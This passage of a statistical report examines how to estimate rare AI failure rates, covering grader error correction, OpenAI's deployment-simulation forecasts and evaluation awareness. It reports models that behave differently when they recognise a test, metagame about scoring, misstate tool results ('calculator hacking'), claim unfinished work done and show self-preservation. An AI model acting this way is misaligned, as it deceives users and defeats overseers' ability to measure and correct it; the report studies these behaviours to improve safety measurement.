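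All these figures treat prompts as independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. If prompts come in families of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes in a family, the variance grows by the factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 520 prompts of AdvBench would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Generating several replies to each prompt has a similar effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which found harmful replies for four of 328 prompts after sampling five replies to each. The report doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so a reader can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, which is the one users face.

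Another way to get more evidence from a test is to make it better at separating risky models from acceptable ones. Suppose an expert campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if risky models fail at a rate of 0.1%. Kaur uses these success rates only as an illustration, and measuring them would require models already known to be risky or acceptable. The result would also show whether an expert can make the model fail, not how often it fails in ordinary traffic.

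### When the grader errs more often than the model

So far, this report has counted as a failure whatever the grading procedure marks as one. If the developer wants the rate at which careful people would see a failure, the grader's mistakes can distort the estimate, and when failures are rare, the mistakes can far outnumber them. Among 30 million conversations with three real failures, a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable replies would produce about 150,000 false alarms.

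Two numbers describe a grader. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. False alarms inflate a low failure rate just as they inflate a small usage share, and the formula is the same. With $\theta$ for the true failure rate, the observed rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, this gives

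$$0.90 \times 0.1\% + 0.005 \times 99.9\% = 0.09\% + 0.50\% = 0.59\%.$$

The observed rate is nearly six times the true one, and about 85% of the flagged replies are acceptable.

Solving for $\theta$ gives the same correction as for usage shares, which appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) as

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the example, it gives $0.000895/0.895 = 0.1\%$, as it should. With the same grader, it lowers the weighted estimate in the running example from 0.74% to 0.27%. It reduces the everyday failure rate from 0.5% to zero, because a model that never failed on an everyday request would also score 0.5% with this grader.

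The two inputs come from a *calibration set* of replies that people have also graded. The developer counts how many of the failures people identified were flagged by the grader, and how many of the acceptable replies it passed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The researchers then used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on a much larger set. They redrew the papers and both rates 10,000 times so that their confidence intervals would include the uncertainty in the rates.

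A calibration set of that size can work well when the outcome being measured is common, but it would be far too small for a rare failure. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and the corrected estimate would be negative whenever the grader flagged fewer than 3.2% of replies.

As with usage shares, the false-positive rate matters most. If the developer in the 0.1% example estimated the specificity as 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would fall slightly below zero, whereas misjudging the sensitivity as 80% would only change it to 0.11%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the calibration labels between failures and acceptable replies to shorten the interval. When failures are rare, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable replies.

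With the correction, estimating a true rate of 0.1% to within plus or minus 0.05 percentage points takes about 95,000 human-graded acceptable replies. If people instead graded a random sample of the traffic without the automatic grader, they would need about 15,000 replies for the same precision. The correction therefore saves human effort only if the developer can reuse the calibration set, in this case for at least seven models or periods.

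Reusing a calibration requires the grader's error rates to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this condition judge invariance when a calibration from one model is applied to another. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is small, meaning that the grader barely distinguishes failures from acceptable replies.

Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, use the correction at Amazon to track the share of customer attention that goes to products with faulty descriptions. They show that the formula also works for weighted rates if the error rates don't change after calibration and are the same for popular and unpopular products. For usage weighting, the second condition means equal error rates in every category, which seems unlikely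 for a grader that judges both recipes and questions about drug doses. A developer can correct each category separately, but then needs a calibration set for each one.

Using the automatic grader to choose which replies people read is often better than choosing them at random. Suppose the grader checks 100,000 randomly chosen replies, of which 100 are real failures, and flags 590. People read all 590 and confirm 90 failures. They also read a random 2,000 of the unflagged replies to look for failures the grader missed, and most likely find none. The failure rate among the 100,000 is then at least 0.09% and, with 95% confidence, at most 0.24%. Reading 2,590 replies chosen at random would typically turn up about three failures and give an interval from 0.02% to 0.34%.

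*Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation*, part of the documentation for the GLIDE software library, tests a refined version of this idea in a simulation. The method selects items for human review with known probabilities, favoring those on which the automatic grader is least reliable, and weights the human verdicts accordingly. With 200 human labels for 4,400 items, the confidence intervals contained the true mean about as often as they should, however weak the grader was. Intervals based on the grader alone almost never contained it. The true mean was 55%, so the simulation doesn't test how the method performs when most samples contain no failures.

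## Rerunning a new model on sampled real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can test an unreleased model on real conversations instead of writing its own evaluation prompts. It cuts each conversation with the old model off after a user's message, leaving a *conversation prefix*, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. If the developer draws the prefixes at random, it doesn't need usage shares, because common requests appear in the sample in about the same proportion as in the traffic.

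Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series by comparing predicted failure rates with the rates observed after release.

### The five steps

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the old model's recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
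3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading instruction for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real traffic and compare.

The last step makes it possible to prove the method wrong. In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts that developers score after release.

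The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 11 kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

### What the random draw guarantees

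Suppose the old model's log contains $N$ eligible user messages. Let $y_i$ be the chance that the new model's reply to prefix $i$, written in the test environment, counts as a failure. Because every prefix has the same inclusion probability, the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of

$$R_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Rerunning a new model on sampled real conversations is design-based inference. For failures too rare for uniform sampling, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's own experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

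The developer wants a different number, $R_{\text{new}}$, the new model's failure rate in its own traffic. The random draw does not connect the two. Getting from $R_{\text{old}}$ to $R_{\text{new}}$ is a transport problem with three premises:

- The prefixes in the new traffic provoke failures as often, on average, as the old ones. Users may bring different requests, and the earlier replies in each conversation will come from the new model rather than the old one.
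- The model has the same instructions, tools and safeguards in the test as in the product.
- The grader has the same error rates on simulated and real replies.

Deployment simulation assumes that the new model will fail as often on next month's real conversations as it does on last month's. A developer can check this assumption against past releases, and it is usually much easier to believe than the assumption behind usage weighting, that testers' prompts and real requests are exchangeable.

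The two methods also work well together. Suppose that a random sample of old prefixes gives failure rates of 0.05% for everyday requests, 2% for health, 5% for distress and 20% for hazardous requests. With the usage shares in the running example, the overall rate is 0.34%. If health questions have since grown from 8% to 12% of traffic, and the share of everyday requests has fallen by the same amount, reweighting the same results gives 0.41%. This is ordinary post-stratification, and it still assumes that the new health questions resemble the old ones.

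### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the researchers used prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 failure types, from Williams and colleagues' appendix.

| Failure type | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
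| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Its forecast rate was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Most of the other forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across the releases studied, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

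Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because GPT-5.4's observed rates range from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that reflects which failures are common will correlate strongly with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also nearly equal, at 1.47× and 1.53×, but the worst error is 21× for the simulation and 5× for the old rates.

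The simulation also underestimated the rates of eight of the 11 types of disallowed or unsafe content. Its forecasts for all 11 add up to 222 per 100,000, against an observed total of 312, so a developer who relied on the total would have expected 29% less of this content than actually occurred.

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a failure will become more or less common. To predict this, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. They also tested a rival method, which predicted that a failure would become more common in traffic if its rate rose on the difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards. They applied both methods to nine failure types over three releases.

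| Change in the observed rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The 92% and 54% apply only to the larger changes. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the method predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Over all 20 failure types, simulation got the direction of the larger changes right 84% of the time.

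All these comparisons use the same grader before and after release, so close agreement shows that a graded failure rate transports well, but not that the grader is right.

### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues published two hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. They expected simulation to predict outcomes more accurately than the previous model's rates did, and more accurately than forecasts derived from the difficult prompts. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

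The table gives one-sided p-values, the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis had no support in any version. The second had some, but the researchers say the final result does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

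The scoring rule explains part of the first result. For a forecast $p$ and $K$ failures among $N$ replies, the penalty per reply is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

which is large when the forecast makes the observed count improbable. A twofold error costs more for a common failure than for a rare one, so a few failure types dominate the average. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained almost as much as it lost on fabricated facts by correctly predicting a threefold rise in misstated tool results. It had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 types.

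The researchers point out that simulation did better where rates changed most. Its estimate was closer than the previous rate for eight of the 11 failure types whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but for only three of the other nine. Splitting the types this way partly determines the result, because the previous rate is always off by at least 1.5× in the first group and is hard to beat when a rate has hardly changed. The developer also does not know before the release which group a failure type belongs to.

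Rerunning a new model on sampled conversations can only predict which failure rates will change. For eight types of failure, the rate forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction for five and in the opposite direction for three: harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that these three would become less common, but they became more common.

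The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% probability of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real traffic found no new type, but this supports the hypothesis only if the audit notices any new type that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is thin. When the researchers applied the audit to a simulation of the earlier GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced, but this is one success on a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

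### Converting difficult prompts into rates

The rival forecasts are the nearest published test of rescaling an unrepresentative evaluation set. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, which is obviously no forecast for ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a conversion for each failure type. With $x$ for the failure rate on difficult prompts and $q$ for the rate in traffic, they found the line

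$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

that best fits GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's $x$ to predict its $q$. (They added half a failure to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

Usage weighting is a special case of this line. It multiplies $x$ by a usage share $W$, so $\log q = \log x + \log W$, which gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \log W$. The fitted line is more flexible because both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from past releases.

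| Failure type | GPT-5.4 on difficult prompts | Converted, per 100,000 | Simulated, per 100,000 | Observed, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
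| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The conversion was more accurate than simulation for harassment, violence and self-harm, but its median error was 1.9×, compared with 1.5× for simulation on the same nine types. It was badly wrong in the last two rows, where GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt but still failed in traffic.

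Dividing the failure rate on difficult prompts by a single number could not have given the observed rate for every type of failure. The rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times the observed rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. The ratio also varied between models for the same type of failure. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2, so a developer who calibrated the test on one model would have been off by a factor of nearly nine on the other.

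The slopes support the same conclusion. Usage weighting requires a slope of 1, but the slopes recalculated from the published rates run from about −1.0 to 0.8 for the eight types with any failures in the fitted data. Two are negative, including the slope for sexual content. On the difficult prompts for that type, GPT-5.2 did better than its two predecessors, with 3.9% failures, but it had the highest failure rate in traffic, 88.7 per 100,000. The fitted line therefore predicted fewer failures in traffic for GPT-5.4 because its test result was worse, and the observed rate was twice the forecast.

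This is a harsh test of rescaling. Three releases give very few points for fitting a line, and chance errors in $x$ flatten the slope. Prompts that earlier models failed on are also less typical of ordinary requests than prompts a team might write to resemble them. Still, the researchers had several past releases to calibrate on, whereas most developers who weight by usage would have no such correction.

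### Why simulated replies differed from real ones

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could rerun it on prefixes from its own traffic. This splits the forecast error into two factors. With $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the failure rate of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate on its own prefixes, and $r(5.4)$ for the observed rate,

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}}.$$

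The first factor compares two sets of prefixes in the same environment. The second compares the same model on the same traffic inside and outside the simulation, so in a perfect simulation it would differ from 1 only by chance. The two can partly cancel when one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from the test environment rather than from changed prefixes, which are where a forecast has to carry over from one population to another. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking miss. They suspect the main cause was generating test replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Simulating tools such as web search is a harder problem.

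In transportability terms, the assumption that failed worst was identical treatment in both places, rather than exchangeability. An evaluation made of hand-written prompts has the same weakness, and weighting it by usage shares does not correct it.

A developer can measure the environment factor before a release by rerunning the *old* model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, and some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance.

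For the forecast itself, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a distortion common to both cancels. As with any transported ratio, multiplying it by the old model's observed rate gives a level:

$$\hat{r}(\text{new}) = r(\text{old}) \times \frac{r(\text{new} \to \text{old})}{r(\text{old} \to \text{old})}.$$

The published GPT-5.4 results allow a rough test of the formula on the nine types in the last table. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's observed rate was 56.0. The formula therefore forecasts 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its observed rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Over all nine types, the median error falls from 1.49× to 1.25×, although three forecasts, including the one for extremism, get noticeably worse or stay just as wrong. The correction fails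 when the environment distorts the two models' rates differently, as it might if only one model had a recurring behavior involving the browser.

Later system cards contain forecasts but not yet a second full test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, but warned that the method sometimes had significant biases. The GPT-5.6 card put the newer model's rate at 8.6 per 100,000, yet simulations of the two models showed no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects changes in the measurement or the traffic. OpenAI states that its procedure had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts; such a check requires the developer to keep the old procedure running.

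By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method mainly for comparisons. It reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI treats this as a signal about its internal risk, since its employees' coding tasks are not a sample of customer use.

### Traffic that changes between releases

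Changed prefixes caused smaller errors than the test environment did, but they limit accuracy in a way that better software cannot fix. The GPT-5.2 prefixes dated from 11 December to 31 January. They stood in for GPT-5.4 replies from 12 to 26 March, so they were between six and 15 weeks old.

Failure rates can change substantially in that time even if the developer releases no new model. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the earlier models and found that the median variation within a model's period of use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The reverse was true for the failure types that varied most, so the biggest jumps tended to come with new models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests explain only part of the variation.

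A correct forecast can be hard to interpret because the model and the traffic may both have changed. If the harassment rate rises by 20% after a release, the new model may be worse, or that month's conversations may have been more likely to lead to harassment. Running both models on the same conversation prefixes separates the two explanations, which before-and-after monitoring cannot do.

The choice of weeks to sample also matters. A long window covers more kinds of request and evens out seasonal swings, while a short one is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. The researchers used a long window and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

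None of these releases fundamentally changed what ChatGPT could do. A new tool or type of product could attract requests that don't appear in the old log at all. That would violate positivity, so Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside a company cannot sample its logs, but they can use public ones. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a 2023–2024 collection that Yu and colleagues also used for their prevalences. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

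Estimates from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for prefixes from recent OpenAI traffic. The 1.75× appears to be a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme misses. An ordinary average of the GPT-5.4 errors would be about 2.6×. An average error below threefold is good for conversations that are two or three years old. WildChat estimates were less reliable for comparing models. They correctly ranked two GPT-5 models by their rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

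*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents a companion analysis with higher error figures. It adds two models, o3 and GPT-5, and uses 19 failure types instead of 20, including biological risk but leaving out sexual content involving minors and awareness of being tested. Some of its figures cover only misaligned behaviour. The table gives the comparable figures, with and without the grader seeing the model's written reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot obtain.

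| Analysis | Models | Failure types | Error with reasoning | Error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | All | 2.44× | – |
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | Misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | Misaligned behaviour | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The like-for-like difference is therefore between 2.5× and 3.6×, and Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models. They also report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to verify that a rate will stay below a fixed limit.

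WildChat gave the largest errors for six types of failure connected with longer tasks and tools, such as calculator hacking or promising to keep working in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other types. The 37-fold figure cannot be on the same scale as the 3.6×, because the six make up most of the eight types behind that average, and an error of this kind is never below 1×. They call the 37-fold figure "raw", which may mean that they did not smooth small counts, in which case a failure that almost never appears in one of the two samples can produce an enormous ratio. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the six types, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear.

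The likely reason is that WildChat contains very little of this kind of use. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Weighting WildChat by current usage shares could correct for too many greetings, but not for missing tasks.

Public prefixes also let researchers compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement is between overall rankings, which may depend largely on common and minor faults, and it provides little evidence about how often any of these models fails in its own traffic.

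To find out whether WildChat can stand in for its own traffic, each developer would have to compare WildChat results with results from its private logs. The published comparisons all come from OpenAI. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may match that company's products and users unusually well. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to run the same check.

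## When behaviour depends on being tested or on what users do next

OpenAI drew the conversations for its GPT-5.4 forecasts at random from real traffic, but the largest errors still came from the test environment. Random sampling and weighting both address which prompts a developer tests, and they rely on the model being as likely to fail on a given prompt in the test as in use.

### Why weights cannot correct the setting

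Let $f(m, x, s)$ be the chance that model $m$ fails on prompt $x$ in setting $s$. The setting includes the standing instructions, the tools, the software that generates the replies, and any sign that a test is under way. A model learns about its setting only through its input, so these signs are technically part of the input, but they count as setting here because they come from the tester's apparatus rather than the user's request. A product can also switch models partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that safety classifiers can hand a conversation to an older model, which made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

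Suppose a developer has solved every problem with its prompts, and tests exactly the requests that users send, in the right proportions $P(x)$. The estimate still has a bias of

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big[f(m,x,\text{test}) - f(m,x,\text{use})\big].$$

Other weights would not help, because a model that passes every test prompt gets a weighted failure rate of zero under any weights, whatever it does in use. More generally, if two models behave identically in the test but differently in use, any formula that uses only the test results will give both the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

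In the running example, suppose the model is more cautious in tests, which halves its failure rate on distress and hazardous requests but changes nothing else. The real failure rates for those categories are then 10% and 40%, and the overall rate is 0.87% instead of 0.74%. The total is off by only 0.13 percentage points because the two categories are rare, but a developer who used the test to judge how the model handles a suicidal user would underestimate its failure rate by half.

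### Mode effects and trial participation

People tend to admit to more drug use on a form they fill in privately than in an interview. Survey statisticians call this a *mode effect*. If 10% of adults have used a drug but only 6% would tell an interviewer, a perfect random sample of interviews gives an unbiased estimate of the 6%. The Horvitz-Thompson proof still holds, but the fixed outcome $y_i$ is now what person $i$ would say to an interviewer. Similarly, an evaluation on randomly drawn requests gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model would fail on them when tested.

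Taking part in a trial can also change the outcome. Participants get extra appointments and reminders, and may take their medicine more faithfully than other patients. When people change their behaviour because they know they are being watched, researchers call this the *Hawthorne effect*, after an American factory where investigators studied workers in the 1920s.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a related point about trials of AI systems in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If doctors get better results with an AI assistant, the trial is evidence for that combination of model, doctors and workflow. The doctors may have caught the model's mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the model would do well on its own.

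Survey researchers can measure a mode effect by assigning people at random to a form or an interview. AI developers can measure the effect of being tested more easily, because they can run the same prompt in a test setting and a deployment setting.

### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are to GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also used monitors to check the tested model's written reasoning, one for statements that the situation was a test and another for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

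| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming | Says it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% | 0% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0% |

Scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues its own goals, and reward-hacking tests check whether it finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Two further tests that OpenAI keeps private had detection rates of 98.9% and 99.5%.

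The traditional tests were usually obvious from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated deployment looks like real use because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation.

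The average for scheming tests depends heavily on one dataset, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. Statements by GPT-5.2 that it was in a test appeared in 43.7% of those transcripts and in only about 1.8% of the rest. For metagaming, the figures were 96.5% and about 11%. Models therefore don't always openly discuss being in a test when they face a scheming evaluation.

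A detection rate near 100% also doesn't prove that the model noticed anything while it was working, because the detector saw the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. A low detection rate doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. Simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, but the simulation still badly underestimated calculator hacking.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

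The cleanest experiments keep the prompt fixed and add a note about the setting. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with an added sentence stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models shown. This shows that behaviour can depend on the setting, and suggests that the original measurement was sound, since the note would make little difference to a model that was already behaving as if it were being tested.

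Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, put 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of them. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Since two nearly opposite messages had almost the same effect, the models may have become more careful after any reminder that the answer mattered. The effects varied widely. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change, but calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B.

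Nayan and colleagues' data don't fully support their description of benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on safety. A model that complies more readily when a request seems hypothetical will look less safe in an artificial test than in use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how a model may adjust its behaviour to pass the test, or may comply more readily because nothing seems to be at stake.

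The direction of the effect may depend on what the model thinks the test measures. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. Models may resemble trial participants who try to please the experimenter. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be more sycophantic also made them better at detecting signs of a test.

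Researchers can also *steer* a model, which means altering its internal activity to weaken or strengthen its recognition of tests. The results are mixed:

- In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made misaligned behaviour more common, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.
- In Claude Mythos Preview, suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings.
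- In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppression left the rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged, while strengthening recognition cut it from 56.7% to 39.9%.

The Nemotron result makes sense if the model hardly suspected a test to begin with. Words indicating suspicion appeared in 0.8% of its normal output, so there was little suspicion to suppress. Steering is also less precise than adding a note, because a model that is less alert to fake content may be easier to fool in general, and would then cooperate more with misuse for reasons unrelated to tests.

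Comparisons without any intervention provide even weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI control of robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But a blatant hazard could cause both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right response might be to refuse, then did what the operator had asked. The researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

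Anthropic's own assessments suggest that the effect is small so far. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects". For Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found cases in which the model complied even though its internal activity marked the environment as a fake test of whether it would refuse.

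Counting a model's statements that it is being tested is a poor way to monitor this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six models' internal signals with their statements and found correlations below 0.19. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add optional type labels to Python code more often in test-like situations. With every statement of awareness removed from its reasoning, one model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

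### When suspicion comes from the task itself

A model's suspicion that it is being tested biases an estimate only if it is stronger in the test than in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the *task* from suspicion caused by the *environment*. If users really bring a strange task to the model, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment. In the notation above, the task is part of $x$, so weighting by the correct usage shares accounts for the suspicion it causes, but weighting cannot correct for suspicion caused by the environment, which is part of $s$.

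Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built a realistic imitation of the programming tool Claude Code. They took ordinary tasks from their colleagues' real sessions and ran them in the imitation. They then showed models a real transcript and an imitation one and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But models could tell that a transcript came from a test when the task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

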